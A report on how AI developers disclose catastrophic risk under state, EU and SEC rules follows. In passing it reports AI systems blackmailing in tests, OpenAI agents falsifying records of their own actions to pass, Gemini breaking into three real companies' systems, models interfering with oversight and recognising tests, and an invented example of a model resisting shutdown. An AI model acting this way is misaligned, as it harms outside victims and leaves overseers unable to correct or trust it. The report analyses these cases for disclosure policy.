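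California law defines a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage and would come about in one of three ways. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Sixty deaths caused by a model evading shutdown would count, but deaths in a chemical plant explosion caused by engineers following a model's faulty advice probably would not. Lost share value never counts as property damage, so an accident could make a developer's shares worthless without meeting the definition.

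A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework explains how the company decides whether a capability is dangerous, uses outside evaluators, responds to incidents and handles the risk that a model it uses internally will get round oversight. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

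A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It can meet this duty by including the summaries in a system card, a document that developers first published voluntarily. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see these.

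Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most types of incident count only if they cause actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts without such harm if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception.

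Claude Opus 4's blackmail at a fictional company would therefore not qualify. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, not their honesty, and some of the agents falsified records of their own actions. But they seem to have done so to get a passing score, which may not amount to subverting OpenAI's monitoring. If OpenAI reported the attack to California, the report is exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the state must publish information about incidents each year, but only anonymised and aggregated.

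### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audit requirements and penalties.

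Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may add further reporting or publication requirements without new legislation. A large private developer must also give the office a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The public often doesn't know who these owners are, as it would for a listed company.

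Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It too takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with 15 days in California (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty to publish a framework and the annual audits both start a year later. Illinois is the first American state to require such audits of frontier developers.

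The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developers they audit. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on the company's internal controls and any material departures from the law's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the company has met its disclosure duties and followed its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

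### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models with "systemic risk" since August 2025. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident can count as serious if it causes a single death or serious harm to property or the environment, so the Act covers accidents far smaller than those in the American definitions.

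A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories to that chapter must assess four risks, including loss of control, for every model with systemic risk. They send the AI Office a framework and a report on each model, but they need to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code's deadlines for incident reports range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

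Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% of 2024 revenue would be about $10.5 billion.

### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force of its own. But a listed company that tells investors it complies with the accord is making a statement of fact, and securities law applies if that statement is false and material.

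Developers also publish their own policies and risk reports. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, commits the company to regular reports on its models' risks and the state of its safeguards. California can penalise a large developer for breaking the framework that SB 53 requires, but not for breaking a promise that appears only in another policy. A cautious lawyer might therefore keep the promises in the required framework modest and put more ambitious ones in other policies.

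### Form 8-K and hacking by a company's own model

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material effects. The US Attorney General can delay publication on grounds of national security or public safety.

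The rule covers unauthorized events that occur on a company's information systems or are conducted "through" them. A model that attacked an outside server from its developer's computers might fit those words, but the rule would apply only if the attack also endangered the developer's own systems or information. A victim that is a listed company must file the Form 8-K if the damage is material. The developer can report the incident voluntarily under Item 8.01, which covers other events that a company considers important to investors.

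Some companies want the item rescinded. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists responses from the National Association of Manufacturers, a bank and several consumer and privacy groups to a petition to rescind it.

### The Gemini break-ins

An incident involving Google's Gemini shows how these rules work in practice. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes a May 2026 test in which the outside evaluator Irregular asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. Gemini had internet access by mistake. It guessed passwords to enter one real company's system and used login details it found online to enter two others.

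Irregular notified the AI developers in late July. The timeline below assumes that Google first learned of the break-ins on 31 July, the latest date consistent with that account.

| Date in 2026 | Event or possible deadline | Rule in force? | Report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems | – | – |
| 31 July | Google learns of the break-ins (assumed) | – | – |
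| 3 August | New York and Illinois authorities, 72 hours | No | No |
| 5 August | EU AI Office, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes | Unclear |
| 6 August | Investors, Form 8-K, if Alphabet found the incident material on 31 July | Yes | Probably not |
| 15 August | California's Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Yes | Probably not |
| 18 September | Google confirms the break-ins after a newspaper report | – | – |
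| 9 November | Investors, last day for Alphabet's report on the quarter to 30 September | Yes | Only if material or needed to keep other statements from misleading |

California's law probably did not apply because there were no reported deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and nothing suggests that Gemini deceived Google. The New York and Illinois laws have shorter reporting deadlines but use the same definition, so they would probably not cover an identical incident in 2027 either.

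Whether European law required Google to report the breach depends on whether the breach was serious and whether the Act covered a model still in testing. The public does not know enough to settle either point. Even if Google had to report, the Commission could not impose fines before 2 August.

Google did notify authorities and made sure that the three companies knew, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*, which does not name the authorities. It said it had no need to announce the matter publicly because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini had stopped itself in all three cases, but the test's isolation had failed, since Gemini should never have been able to reach the internet.

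The delay between May and late July would have been a problem even for a far more serious incident. The American deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, and the state laws do not require an outside evaluator to report anything. Irregular could have alerted California as a member of the public, but SB 53 did not require it to.

### The incident rules compared

| Rule | Who receives the report | Trigger | Deadline | Public? | Maximum penalty | Private companies |
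|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Anonymised information only | $1 million per violation | Covered |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Anonymised information only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Covered |
| SB 315, from 2027 | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Anonymised information only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Covered |
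| EU AI Act and code | EU AI Office | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | Mostly confidential | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Covered |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Investors and the public | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after finding it material | Yes | No fixed maximum for the company | Only if they report to the SEC |
| White House accord | No recipient reported | None reported | None reported | – | None | Signatories only |

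The state penalties are tiny for a company the size of Alphabet, which earned $1 million in revenue about every 90 seconds in 2024. California's penalty provision applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing that fine.

New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits over violations of their laws, and only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under that state's law, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Investors, by contrast, can sue over misleading filings without waiting for an official to act.

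SB 53 also protects some employees whom federal securities law does not. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk even if their employer has broken no rule. They can sue if the company retaliates.

### Conflicting statements

All three state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The bans extend beyond the documents that the laws require, and appear to cover prospectuses, blog posts and interviews. A state attorney general does not have to show that anyone bought shares or lost money. California's ban was in force when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The fine would be trivial for Anthropic, but a court's finding that a passage was misleading could help investors who sued over the same words.

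A company's system card may conclude that a new model poses little catastrophic risk while its prospectus warns of existential danger from advanced AI. Both can be true, because the system card covers one model at its release and the prospectus also covers future models. The company can prevent confusion by stating which models and what period each document covers.

SpaceX's AI business is almost certainly large enough that SB 53 requires it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, yet the business risk factors in SpaceX's prospectus do not mention catastrophic risk from AI. Publishing a framework does not concede that the risk is material to shareholders, but it would make it hard for SpaceX to argue that nobody there had considered the question.

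A confidential incident report could conflict more sharply with a developer's securities filings. To report a model's deception as a critical safety incident, a developer must accept that the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. That would be hard to reconcile with telling investors in its next quarterly report that its risk factors had not materially changed. The company would have some defence, because "material" need not mean the same thing in both laws. Investors might never see the incident report unless they obtained it in a lawsuit, but California may pass it to the federal government, which includes the SEC. New York may also share a developer's confidential assessments of internal risk with other agencies.

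From 2027 a developer may have to report an incident to New York within 72 hours, before it has decided whether the incident is material to investors. Early reports often contain mistakes, and the state laws allow developers to amend them. A company that told the state an incident was grave and later told investors it was minor would need a record of what it had learned in between.

Illinois's audits will make public some conflicts between what companies tell investors and what they do. If a company's annual report for 2028 describes a rigorous safety framework and the auditor finds that the company did not follow it, shareholders will be able to read both documents.

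## What should a filing say about catastrophic harm and resistance to shutdown?

An AI developer's warnings would be most useful to investors if they gave dates, test results and the amount of money at stake. Research on ordinary companies supports this, although the effects it finds are small. American rules don't clearly require most of these details, but a company can volunteer them. Anthropic's prospectus contained some of them, mostly about past events and who controls the company.

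### What investors learn from risk factors

In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013) found evidence against the common criticism that risk factors are boilerplate. They studied reports published after the SEC extended the risk-factor requirement to annual reports in 2005. Companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the types of risk they actually faced. Companies that used more risk-related words also had more volatile share prices afterwards, even after the researchers allowed for past volatility. However, word counts don't measure whether a particular paragraph is useful.

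In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific risk-factor sections were by counting names of people, places and organizations, dates, times, percentages and sums of money, then dividing the total by the section's length. Their sample of 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011 averaged about five such details per 100 words. An increase in specificity of one standard deviation, a typical difference between reports, was associated with an extra share-price movement of 0.08 percentage points in the three days around filing, compared with an average movement of about 4%. The association was strongest for dates and sums of money, and was not statistically significant for names.

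These price movements could go in either direction, so they do not show that prices became more accurate. Hope and colleagues found better evidence of accuracy in 627 sets of forecasts by Morgan Stanley analysts, who had to give an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each share. The gap between the two values helped predict how much the price would differ from the analyst's main forecast, but only for companies with highly specific risk factors.

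The effect on share prices appeared only among companies that reported no research and development costs. These companies presumably have fewer secrets to protect. Hope and colleagues also found that companies with more to lose to competitors wrote less specifically. Investors in research-heavy companies may therefore have seen few details worth reacting to. An AI developer that wanted to inform its investors would have to be specific despite a strong commercial reason to stay vague.

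Changes in wording can matter more than the wording itself. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared successive reports by American companies from 1995 to 2014. Companies that made large changes went on to perform worse than companies that made small ones, and changes to risk factors were especially informative. The best of several strategies for betting on this difference would have earned 1.88 percentage points a month more than common market risks explain. Share prices barely reacted when the reports came out, which suggests that most investors missed the changes.

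*The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that updated their risk factors in quarterly filings had significantly lower returns around the filing date than companies that did not. Investors presumably notice a labelled update in a short quarterly report more easily than a few altered sentences in a long annual one.

None of these studies concerns warnings about AI, and none could test a warning about human extinction. They give a developer good reason to include dates and figures and to point out what has changed, but they cannot show how much an investor would gain from knowing how often a model resorts to blackmail in tests.

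### What analysts wanted from Anthropic

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Morningstar he would look for information about serious safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring, and whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. He also asked how much computing capacity Anthropic had contracted for 2027 and 2028, how much was under construction, and what would happen if it arrived late.

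| What Rolfes wanted | What Anthropic disclosed | What press reports do not mention |
|---|---|---|
| Safety incidents | Four break-ins, with sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours | What the break-ins cost |
| Governance | The powers of the trust and the founders | Who can stop a training run or a release |
| Testing and monitoring | Gaps in monitoring, and models' awareness of tests | Failure rates |
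| Effect of safeguards on releases | A training delay of more than a month | Revenue lost through the delay |
| Computing capacity | Contracts by provider, and $895.4 billion in total commitments | How much of the capacity is under construction |

The contracts include $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, according to figures quoted in thezvi. Anthropic gave such figures for ordinary business risks. Judging by the coverage, it gave hardly any for the behaviour of its models. An investor could learn that a model had broken into another organization's system, but not how to estimate the possible cost of another break-in.

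Anthropic was more specific in the misuse section, where its account of the Chinese hacking group gave a month, a product and an approximate number of targets. It could have described resistance to shutdown in similar detail.

### Incidents and test results

**Past incidents** would show investors whether failures are becoming more frequent and how quickly the company finds them. For example, Anthropic first disclosed its January 2026 break-ins in September. If it took most of that time to discover them, investors have reason to worry about its monitoring as well as its models.

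Anthropic also wrote that AI models, including its own, had tried to interfere with systems used to evaluate or oversee them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. A reader would want to know how often the models tried this and whether they succeeded.

The main objection is that details could embarrass the victims or help hackers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not identify the outside organizations. A table could omit the organizations' names and the method of attack but still give the months each incident happened and was discovered, the model, the type of harm and the cost so far.

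**Test results for self-preserving behaviour** would let investors compare one model with the next, but they could mistake a single percentage for a forecast. The 84% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4, for example, means little without the test conditions. A company should therefore report the number of runs and the model's instructions and options, and repeat the same test on successive models. It could put the full results in the system card and the main ones in the filing.

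A filing should state **the limits of the tests** so that investors know how far to trust a good score. Suppose a model never resists shutdown in 200 independent runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 1.5%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of never resisting in 200 runs. If customers shut the model down a million times a year under similar conditions, a 1.5% rate would mean about 15,000 failures a year.

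More runs would not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that dangerous capabilities may change suddenly as models get larger. The prospectus also admits that monitoring does not cover every use of the models, inside or outside the company. Describing these gaps precisely would help attackers, and perhaps the models themselves, but the company could safely say whether it monitors, for example, less than half of customer use or more than 90%.

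### Pauses, decision-makers and insurance

Disclosing **capability thresholds** would help investors see when a company's safety policy might interrupt its revenue. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* distinguishes a planned pause from an emergency withdrawal. A planned pause stops work on the next model, begins before release or before a set threshold, and follows a rule the company accepted in advance. Anthropic met the first two conditions when it delayed the early training of a new model for more than a month while it strengthened protection against theft. Press reports don't show whether an existing rule required the delay.

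A delay could put a lot of revenue at risk. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to thezvi. If 80% of it came from models less than six months old, as in an earlier reported quarter, those models brought in about $13.4 billion. Losing a tenth of that to a delay would reduce revenue by about $1.3 billion a quarter. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on AI benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, so the company could also lose its advantage over rivals during a long pause.

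Companies could avoid revealing their launch plans by giving the share of revenue from models near a threshold instead of release dates. They could reduce the risk of being sued by investors for failing to pause as promised by saying plainly whether the pause is a commitment and whether it depends on what competitors do. A good warning also helps legally, because risk factors may count as the cautionary language that protects a company's forecasts (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018, *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*). For a newly listed developer, that protection would begin with the reports it files after listing.

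A company could name **the person or committee that can stop a model**, since a threshold is of little use if nobody has the authority to enforce it. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus explains who elects its directors and describes it as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that lets a company skip some requirements for independent directors. Investors can't tell from those details who decides whether to halt a training run. A company could also list the findings that staff must report to the decision-maker and say how often in the past year the decision-maker delayed or refused a release. This would reveal few trade secrets. Executives may dislike committing themselves to a procedure before a crisis, but they could reserve the right to depart from it if they later disclosed that they had.

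Uninsured losses matter to lenders as well as shareholders. *The Effect of Risk Factor Disclosures* (Chiu et al., 2017) found that the price of credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults, fell significantly after companies began publishing risk factors, perhaps because investors demanded less extra payment for uncertainty. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, so clearer disclosure might reduce its borrowing costs too.

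The company could list the main exclusions in its insurance and give a broad range for its total cover, since publishing the exact limits might encourage larger claims. It could also say what would happen if it faced uninsured losses of, say, $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Investors would learn roughly how large a loss would force the company to borrow or go bankrupt, without relying on an estimate of the damage from an AI catastrophe, which would be mostly guesswork.

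### AI-built models and changing commitments

**Using AI to build AI** can speed up growth, but it can also carry a flaw from one model to the next. Investors would learn most if companies published the share of research or code that AI produces together with the share of that work that people review. If the first rose while the second fell, that would be a warning sign.

Developers may regard these figures as trade secrets because they reveal how quickly rivals could catch up. That argument is weak for a company like Anthropic that has already published similar measurements. A company that has not done so could publish a range after a three-month delay. It would also need to keep its definitions constant, since counting lines of code would give a very different result from counting research projects.

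**Changes to safety commitments** are easy to miss, as the research on altered wording suggests, and few shareholders will find one changed word in a 186-page report such as Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. That report had a section on changes to Anthropic's policy, including new thresholds for AI-driven research and for biological and chemical weapons. Citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that models tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

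A quarterly filing could include a table showing the old wording of a safety policy, the new wording and the reason for the change. Companies may fear that investors will assume every change weakens the policy, although some make it stricter. Giving the reason, as California already requires for material changes to a safety framework, would help investors tell the difference. The table could also include a consistently defined figure for safety spending.

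### An invented risk factor, rewritten

This risk factor is invented, but its style is common:

> *Our models may behave in unexpected ways.* Our AI models could behave in ways we do not intend, including by resisting human control. This could harm our reputation, business, financial condition and results of operations.

A more specific version might read as follows. The company, the model and all the figures are also invented.

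> *Our models have resisted shutdown in tests, and a similar failure in a customer's system could force us to withdraw our main product.* In March 2027 we ran 400 tests in which our model Heron 2 learned that an operator would shut it down before it finished a coding task. It blocked or delayed the shutdown in 36 tests (9%). In another 400 tests we told it that shutdown took priority over the task, and it resisted in two (0.5%). Our previous model resisted in 5% of the first set of tests and 1% of the second. We designed the tests to provoke resistance, so these rates do not predict how often it would occur in ordinary use. In about 30% of the tests Heron 2 wrote that it might be in a test, and it may behave differently when it does not suspect one. As of 30 April 2027 we knew of no case in a customer's system, but we monitor only about 70% of customer use. Heron 2 brought in $520 million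 of our $900 million revenue in the first quarter of 2027, and we could lose most of that revenue while the model was unavailable. Our insurance would pay at most $50 million towards claims from such an incident.

The new heading replaces "may" with "have", which removes the suggestion that the behaviour has never occurred. It also includes the commercial consequence, so someone who reads only the headings learns why the tests matter.

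The two sets of tests distinguish a model that misunderstands its instructions from one that ignores them. Heron 2 resists shutdown more often than the previous model by default, but less often when told that shutdown takes priority. A company could mislead investors by publishing only the second result.

The sentence about provoking resistance stops readers from treating 9% as a forecast. SEC staff often object to reassuring language in risk factors, but this sentence corrects a likely misunderstanding and does not praise the company's safeguards. A description of the safeguards would belong in the business section. The 70% figure is necessary because "we know of no case" would otherwise sound as though the company had looked everywhere.

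The revenue and insurance figures replace the phrase about harm to "business, financial condition and results of operations", which would fit almost any risk. The American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* notes that investors find it hard to connect long risk sections with particular items in the accounts, and describes a study that tests two-way links between them. In an online filing, the $520 million could link to the revenue table.

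The rewritten version also has to be specific about both causes and consequences. In experiments reported in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*, specific information about a risk's causes made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable, while specific information about its consequences made them less willing. A developer that explained at length why its model resisted shutdown, but said little about the consequences, might therefore make investors more comfortable than they should be.

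### Probability and magnitude in European law

Even the rewritten version gives no probability of a serious accident. An American company does not have to provide one, but Article 16 of the EU Prospectus Regulation (2017) requires companies to assess how likely each risk is to occur and how much harm it would do. The article also limits risk factors to those that are specific to the company or its securities and material to an informed investment decision. A 2024 amendment rules out generic risk factors and those that serve only as disclaimers. The vague example above would probably fail this test.

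Article 16 does not require a numerical probability. The company may publish its assessment on a scale of low, medium and high, but a single rating might be "medium" for both a small chance of bankruptcy and a large chance of a moderate fine. For catastrophic AI risk, separate ratings for probability and magnitude would be clearer, each with a stated period.

Anthropic already makes judgements of this kind outside its prospectus. In the *Risk Report*, the company says it is "very unlikely" that the models covered are severely misaligned across most situations in a way that testing has missed. But it considers catastrophic harm from such misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In September, according to Boston 25 News, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that in six to 12 months AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet by directing a swarm of agents.

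Verbal ratings can mislead because one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean one chance in ten, and another one in a thousand. In the earlier share-price illustration, those readings imply falls of 21% and 0.25%. An exact probability could suggest false precision, so a company could instead choose between broad bands, such as below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10% and above 10% over ten years. It should say who made the estimate and how far the company's senior staff disagreed. If they could not agree on a band, the company could publish the range of their answers.

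## Should regulators require AI-specific disclosure?

No American securities rule specifically requires AI developers to disclose test results, insurance limits or rough odds of disaster, though they can do so voluntarily. An SEC advisory committee has asked for guidance on AI, but the SEC's chairman has rejected the request, and the main bills in Congress would send safety information to other agencies. The record of earlier disclosure rules favours a narrow requirement over a broad one, because rules requiring companies to report events, dates and costs have worked better than rules requiring them to take a position on a disputed subject.

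### The advisory committee's recommendation

On 4 December 2025, the Investor Advisory Committee, a panel that Congress created to give investors' views to the SEC, approved a non-binding recommendation on AI. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wanted companies to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence" and to disclose how their boards oversee its use, if at all. It also wanted them to report AI's material effects on their internal operations separately from its effects on consumer products. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the committee suggested adding these disclosures to existing parts of Regulation S-K, such as those covering the company's business,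 legal proceedings, cybersecurity, and management's discussion and analysis (MD&A). Companies would have up to a year to prepare.

The committee complained that existing disclosure is "uneven and inconsistent". It cited figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies saw AI as a material risk, but only 15% disclosed anything about board oversight of AI.

The committee's examples included an airline that uses AI to set prices and a financial firm that spends research money on AI-driven investment advice. Catastrophic risk was not its concern. Crowell & Moring's list of provisions does not include Item 105. A frontier developer that followed the recommendation would have to describe its board's oversight of AI, which would be useful in Anthropic's case. The developer could probably still leave out a model's resistance to shutdown.

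SEC chairman Paul Atkins replied on the day of the vote in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). He said investors could rely on the SEC's principles-based rules, which set a general test, such as materiality, and leave companies to apply it. He urged the SEC not to write new requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business.

Commissioner Hester Peirce asked in *Iceboxes And Soapboxes* (2025) why disclosure should be uniform when companies use AI so differently. She also thought that asking about board oversight might push companies to set up a "superfluous" oversight function. Her colleague Mark Uyeda was a little more sympathetic. In *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), he called the committee's use of existing rules pragmatic, but warned against turning securities law into a "backdoor attempt to regulate AI". Only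 Caroline Crenshaw, the Commission's last Democrat, welcomed the recommendation. She was about to leave the Commission when she called it "very helpful" in *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025).

Atkins repeated his position in a speech on AI in March 2026. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* reports him saying that disclosure would lose its discipline if each new technology became "a pretext for new line items". He also showed interest in a "materiality overlay" for Regulation S-K in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*. This would presumably let a company skip a required item if the information would not matter to its investors. Each company and its lawyers would then still decide whether to disclose AI incidents, even if regulators added an item on them.

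The SEC still intends to police the accuracy of what companies choose to disclose. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that "enforcement will be present" where disclosures fall short, according to National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026). He was discussing accuracy in general, and the article applies his remarks mainly to companies' spending on AI.

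### Proposals from researchers, legislators and shareholders

One of the most detailed plans for an SEC rule comes from the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, a non-profit. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes copying the SEC's approach to cybersecurity, with guidance on what is material, a Form 8-K item for AI incidents and an annual section on AI governance and risk. Its examples of incidents include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that a company must correct for large numbers of customers.

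In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025), Strauss and O'Reilly deliberately leave human extinction out of their argument for disclosure. They contrast the story of a runaway superintelligence with one about ordinary commercial pressure, and write that "only one belongs in corporate filings", meaning the second. The break-ins of 2026 are hard to assign to either story, because models trying to complete tests broke into real companies, and the developers running those tests were competing to release better products. Investors could want to know about such break-ins whatever they think of superintelligence.

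Researchers who focus on severe risks have often written about disclosure to people other than investors. In 2024, the legal scholar Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed that frontier developers report safety-critical information to people in government, industry and civil society who could act on it.

Bills in Congress take a similar approach. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, undergo two outside audits a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan has since been reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues,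 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to tell it within 72 hours if an assessment found an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. None of the reports on these bills mentions a role for the SEC.

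The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring expects them to press for legislation on frontier models (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Committees can get some information without a new law, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

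California may act first on safety spending. State senator Josh Becker has announced a Frontier AI Safety Act that would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and have it independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

Shareholders can propose a vote on whether a company should publish a report. In 2024, proposals for reports on the use of AI won about 37% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix, though neither proposal was about catastrophic risk. This route has since become harder. According to Mondaq's *2026 SEC And Corporate Governance Update*, the SEC stopped judging most disputes over which proposals a company may exclude for the 2025–26 season, and agreed not to object if the company said it had a reasonable basis for excluding one. An existing SEC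 rule also requires even large shareholders to hold their stock for a year before making a proposal, so people who bought in Anthropic's offering must wait until November 2027, and the founders could then outvote them.

### Comparable answers and the cost of silence

Models from both SpaceX and Anthropic had used blackmail in published tests, but apparently only Anthropic told investors about such behaviour. If regulators required both companies to answer the same question about it, investors would not have to guess whether a company's silence meant that nothing had happened, that the company thought the matter immaterial or that nobody had considered it.

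Peirce's point that companies differ is a good objection to a single AI disclosure rule for thousands of companies. It is a weaker objection to a rule for a few frontier developers with similar products, although their test results would be hard to compare unless they all ran the same tests. Incidents are easier to compare, because a model's break-in at an outside company means much the same thing whoever trained the model.

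A specific question would also make it riskier for a company to conceal an incident. After *Macquarie*, shareholders generally cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over an omission that makes no other statement misleading. But if a form required companies to answer yes or no to whether any of their models had entered an outside system without permission, a company that falsely answered "no" would have made an untrue statement. Under a rule that required companies to discuss such events only if they were material, a company could still write nothing.

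Supporters hope a rule would also reduce stock phrases. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as licensing agreements and financial results. This pattern is weak evidence that companies were hiding incidents, since the period ended before the earliest break-in that Anthropic or OpenAI has disclosed.

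freewritings.law, a blog on securities law, expects a rule to produce more boilerplate. If companies had to describe their boards' oversight of AI, the blog argues, probably none would admit to having no need for any, so they would all write something generic. That is probably right about oversight. Companies would find it harder to give a generic answer to a question about how many times something happened, and when.

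### Harm that shareholders do not bear

Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so managers who serve them have too little reason to prevent or describe damage far greater than the company's value. Supporters of a disclosure rule can argue that published warnings would let customers, insurers and legislators respond to dangers that the share price does not reflect.

The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* starts from the same fact but concludes that disclosure is not nearly enough. It argues that limited liability is fair only if insurance, regulation or compensation can deal with the harm companies do, and that nobody can be compensated for extinction. It calls for postponing share sales by frontier developers until Congress has created licensing, independent safety tests and a legal power to stop dangerous work.

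Atkins objects for a different reason. He has complained that interest groups, politicians and at times the SEC itself have "weaponized" disclosure for social and political ends, as quoted in PLI's *Chairman Atkins' Speech*. The securities laws let the SEC consider the public interest as well as investor protection, but Uyeda denies that this allows it to set national corporate governance standards. He would presumably say the same about AI safety standards.

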